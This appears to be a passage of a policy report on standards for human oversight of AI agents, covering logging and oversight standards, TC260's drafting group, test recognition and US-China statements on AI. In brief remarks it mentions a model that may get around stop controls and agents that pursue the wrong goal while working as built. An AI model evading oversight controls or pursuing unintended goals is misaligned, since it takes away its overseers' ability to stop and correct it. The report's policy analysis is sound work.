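Passing both tests would not be enough in the EU, because Article 14 also requires that overseers can understand the system and interpret its output, which a stop test doesn't measure.

### International and European standards

The logging clause is further along than the others because an international standard on logging is almost finished. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), went to a vote from November 2025 to February 2026, and by June it had reached the final draft stage, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. The American standards body ANSI runs the secretariat of the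 responsible committee, SC 42, and China has a vote on the committee, so both countries can influence the text.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of the European logging standard, also builds on ISO/IEC 24970. The draft cites it as a "normative reference", which means that some or all of its content counts as part of the European requirements. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft distinguishes between changes inside an AI system, such as in its performance, and changes outside it, such as new users. If China also adopted ISO/IEC 24970 as a national standard, one information model would serve both markets. Chinese drafters have already come close to this with their definition of controllability.

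Work on oversight is further behind. ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends the earlier specification on controllability, TS 8200. It applies to all types of organisations and covers a system's whole life. A 12-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and there is no record of a published standard. Because the document offers guidance, a company couldn't use it as a set of pass-or-fail tests even after publication, but Chinese or EU drafters could turn parts of it into requirements.

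The European oversight standard will be more demanding because it has to support a legal duty. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, wrote its *Human oversight guideline* (December 2025) to help companies until the standard is ready. The guideline still referred to a single planned standard on logging, transparency and oversight. Oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3, and DIN took comments on it in Germany until 7 October 2026.

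Several of its section headings correspond to gaps in the Chinese texts. One section covers how quickly a person must react, whereas TC260 sets no time limit for a takeover. Others cover systems too fast for a person to intervene in real time, overloaded overseers, and tests for automation bias. China's mandatory standard is due by late December 2027, so its drafters could study how the European text handles these issues before they finish.

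European standards bodies have also tried to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows delayed AI standards to skip the formal vote if the consultation goes well, and leaves remaining comments for the next version. This helps companies that need a standard before December 2027, but late Chinese or American suggestions may have to wait for that next version. Following a standard creates a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act only after the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal.

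World trade law gives international standards some extra force. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base mandatory product rules on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. China's planned standard on agents could fall under this rule, and ISO/IEC 24970 is nearly complete. But the agreement covers goods, so the case for applying it is stronger for an agent preinstalled on a phone than for one that runs in the cloud.

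### Foreign companies in the Chinese drafting group

WG9, the TC260 group responsible for the mandatory standard, has 89 member organisations. According to SESEC, they include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. These companies sell products in all three markets, so they can point out when a Chinese draft would force them to build a second stop button or log. Members also vote, as they did in July on the six sector guides.

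The five companies probably have modest influence, since they make up less than 6 percent of the membership and China Mobile leads the drafting. They have commercial reasons to prefer a standard that their existing products meet, whether or not it gives users better control. None of the five represents the job applicants or app users whom the standard affects.

When TC260 set up WG9, it also set up Study Group 1 (SG1), which tracks international cybersecurity standards, compares them with Chinese ones and supports Chinese proposals abroad. Clause 3 of the Agent Opinions also calls for active participation in writing international standards. SG1 could use its comparisons to show WG9 where a Chinese draft uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense, as with "rollback". However, SG1's remit, as SESEC describes it, doesn't expressly include adopting foreign proposals.

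### Sharing norms through protocols

Companies can also share a norm without a regulator by building it into the protocols their software uses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical rules, lets anyone take part. Alibaba has worked with the American companies Cisco and Okta on a proposed framework for authorising what agents do, including when one agent passes a task to another. Casper and Mindermann present it as an example of least privilege. The proposal has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it.

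A finished IETF standard, RFC 9421, already helps verify an agent's identity. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses it to sign every web request, so a website can check that the request came from the agent. A supplier in Shenzhen could check a German buyer's agent in the same way, without looking it up in a national registry. The signature wouldn't prove that the buyer had authorised the order, but the Alibaba, Cisco and Okta proposal could help with that.

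The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is a more political route to shared norms. Its members are governments, its recommendations are voluntary, and Chinese companies are very active in its working groups. Some Western governments distrust it as a place to design internet technology, partly because Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed a redesign of the internet's basic protocols there in 2019. An ITU recommendation on agents might therefore spread quickly in developing countries but slowly in the US.

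Governments already meet often to discuss AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists a G7 summit, the first UN dialogue on AI governance with all 193 member states, the ITU's summit and preparations for the Shanghai AI conference within about six weeks. The risk is that each meeting produces its own vocabulary.

Industry groups may settle some of these norms first. Geopolitechs reports that Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation association that works on identity, authorisation and tool use for agents and plans to cooperate with the IETF. Geopolitechs also warns that incompatible Chinese and American agents could split the AI world, much as national barriers have split the internet.

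### Would one country's test count in another?

Clause 12 of the Agent Opinions calls for "mutual recognition of certification and testing results" for agents. This most likely means recognition within China, so that an agent tested in Shanghai, for example, wouldn't have to be tested again in Chongqing. The clause doesn't mention foreign results, and the surrounding text is about building up China's own testing services.

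Countries could in principle recognize each other's test results for AI agents. Under the international CB scheme for electrical products, a laboratory's safety report from one member country can serve as the basis for certification in another. China, the US and many EU countries take part. The scheme works because the laboratories test against the same IEC standards. Agents have no such standard yet, so an agreement to recognize test results would come after one is developed.

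There are two ways to use foreign tests under EU law. Article 39 of the AI Act allows testing bodies outside the EU to do official assessments if their country has an agreement with the EU, but China has no such agreement for AI. The second way needs no agreement and is more useful in the short term. For most high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body, so the company selling the recruitment agent could include a Chinese laboratory's report on stopping the agent in its technical file, provided that the test fits the EU requirement. A regulator could still question the report.

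Getting China to accept European test results is harder. If companies must meet China's mandatory standard to sell there, the authorities will probably want results from laboratories that China has approved. A European company might then need to have its agent tested twice, even if both laboratories followed the same procedure. The cost would fall mostly on small companies, because large ones such as Microsoft and Siemens already have staff in China.

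### Scientists who agree more than their governments

The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Zhou Bowen, who chairs WG9, sat on its steering committee with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Other contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei, the EU's AI Office and CAICT, the Chinese state institute that helped write AIIA's guide. The contributors took part as individuals, so their agreement doesn't commit any government or company. The contributor list includes nobody from a US government agency.

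The companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including traceable identity, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. It divides the work for each principle among the companies that build agents, those that use them and those that host them. Because Zhou leads the Chinese drafting group, the report is one of the more direct ways for international principles to influence the mandatory standard.

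The report is less reliable as a guide to what the law requires. Casper and Mindermann write that TC260's Framework 2.0 "mandates" certain controls, although the framework is voluntary. They also identify automatic, tamper-evident logs as a common baseline, but Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs and doesn't mention tampering. A company that treated this baseline as existing law would overestimate its obligations.

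The scientists also acknowledge that their controls address agents that are compromised, misused or faulty, but not agents that work as built and still pursue the wrong goal. TC260's Framework 3.0 and the EU's code for general-purpose models both cover that danger, which governments say is one of their greatest concerns.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The US and Chinese governments published nearly identical statements on AI after Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions human oversight or defines an incident, though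 the term would presumably cover the break-in at Hugging Face and not a purchasing agent that orders too many boxes.

Anything more specific comes from officials' accounts. In prepared remarks before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. This was an American expectation, not a joint text. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

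After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America did not find this agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke, China's account used the broader phrase about keeping AI "always under human control". By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included that agreement in its written summary.

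Bessent's account concerns military decisions, so even a written version would do little to regulate the recruitment agent. The word "involved" also requires little, because it covers a person who approves a target in nine seconds.

Exchanging testing methods could matter more for ordinary agents. American and Chinese engineers could run the same stop test on their own models and compare the procedures without sharing any model. Each side would have to send people who know how to test models. At the first US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and authorise the next steps, leaders' support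 creates "a channel rather than a process". The dialogue also leaves out the EU, which would have to join any common test separately.

### Obstacles, and how far they can be overcome

**Security restrictions.** A Chinese agent could pass every shared test and still face restrictions in the US. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the US government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's most capable models. Because these limits concern who made a model and who can use it, adding a stop button would not remove them.

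But an agent consists of a model and the software around it, and the stop control and the log are part of the software. The company selling the recruitment agent could use a Chinese model in Shenzhen and an American one in Chicago, with the same controls. The laboratory would have to repeat the tests with each model, since one may be better at getting around the controls, but the company would still save the cost of designing a second oversight system.

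The EU and China also want oversight for partly different purposes, and this difference is harder to deal with. If the Chinese authorities ordered a provider to halt an agent that was collecting complaints about an official, the provider would use the same control it uses to protect customers from faulty payments.

A shared clause can avoid part of this problem by describing only what a person can do and how quickly it takes effect. The clause on stopping does this, and it gives the power to stop the agent to someone the operator has authorised. It neither expands nor limits a government's power to order a shutdown. A more reliable stop button could also make censorship more reliable, but existing controls carry the same risk, because a provider that runs the agent on its own servers can already switch it off.

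State access to logs is the most serious objection, and it has only a partial answer. If logs everywhere have the same fields, investigators can search them more easily, and under the third point of the logging clause they could see who approved what. However, a common format doesn't require common storage. An employer in Hamburg could keep its logs in Germany, encrypt them and hold the only key, so the provider's staff in Shenzhen would have nothing readable to hand over. European law already pushes companies in this direction. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely because it let staff in China see European users' data without adequately protecting that data.

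This doesn't help an employer in Shenzhen, whose logs are subject to Chinese law whatever their format. A shared rule could at least require companies to record every time someone, including an official, reads the log. China might reject such a rule for security investigations, and American agencies might object too, since US courts can order companies to keep some demands for data secret.

The EU can't recognise a US certificate for agent oversight if no US law requires one. Voluntary standards can still gain force in the US through government contracts and lawsuits. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, federal agencies generally use standards from bodies such as ISO instead of their own where practical. An agency that buys an AI recruitment agent could therefore ask in the contract for logs that follow ISO/IEC 24970. A private employer in Chicago wouldn't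 have to keep such logs, but its lawyers might want them, because a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination will ask how the agent made the decision.
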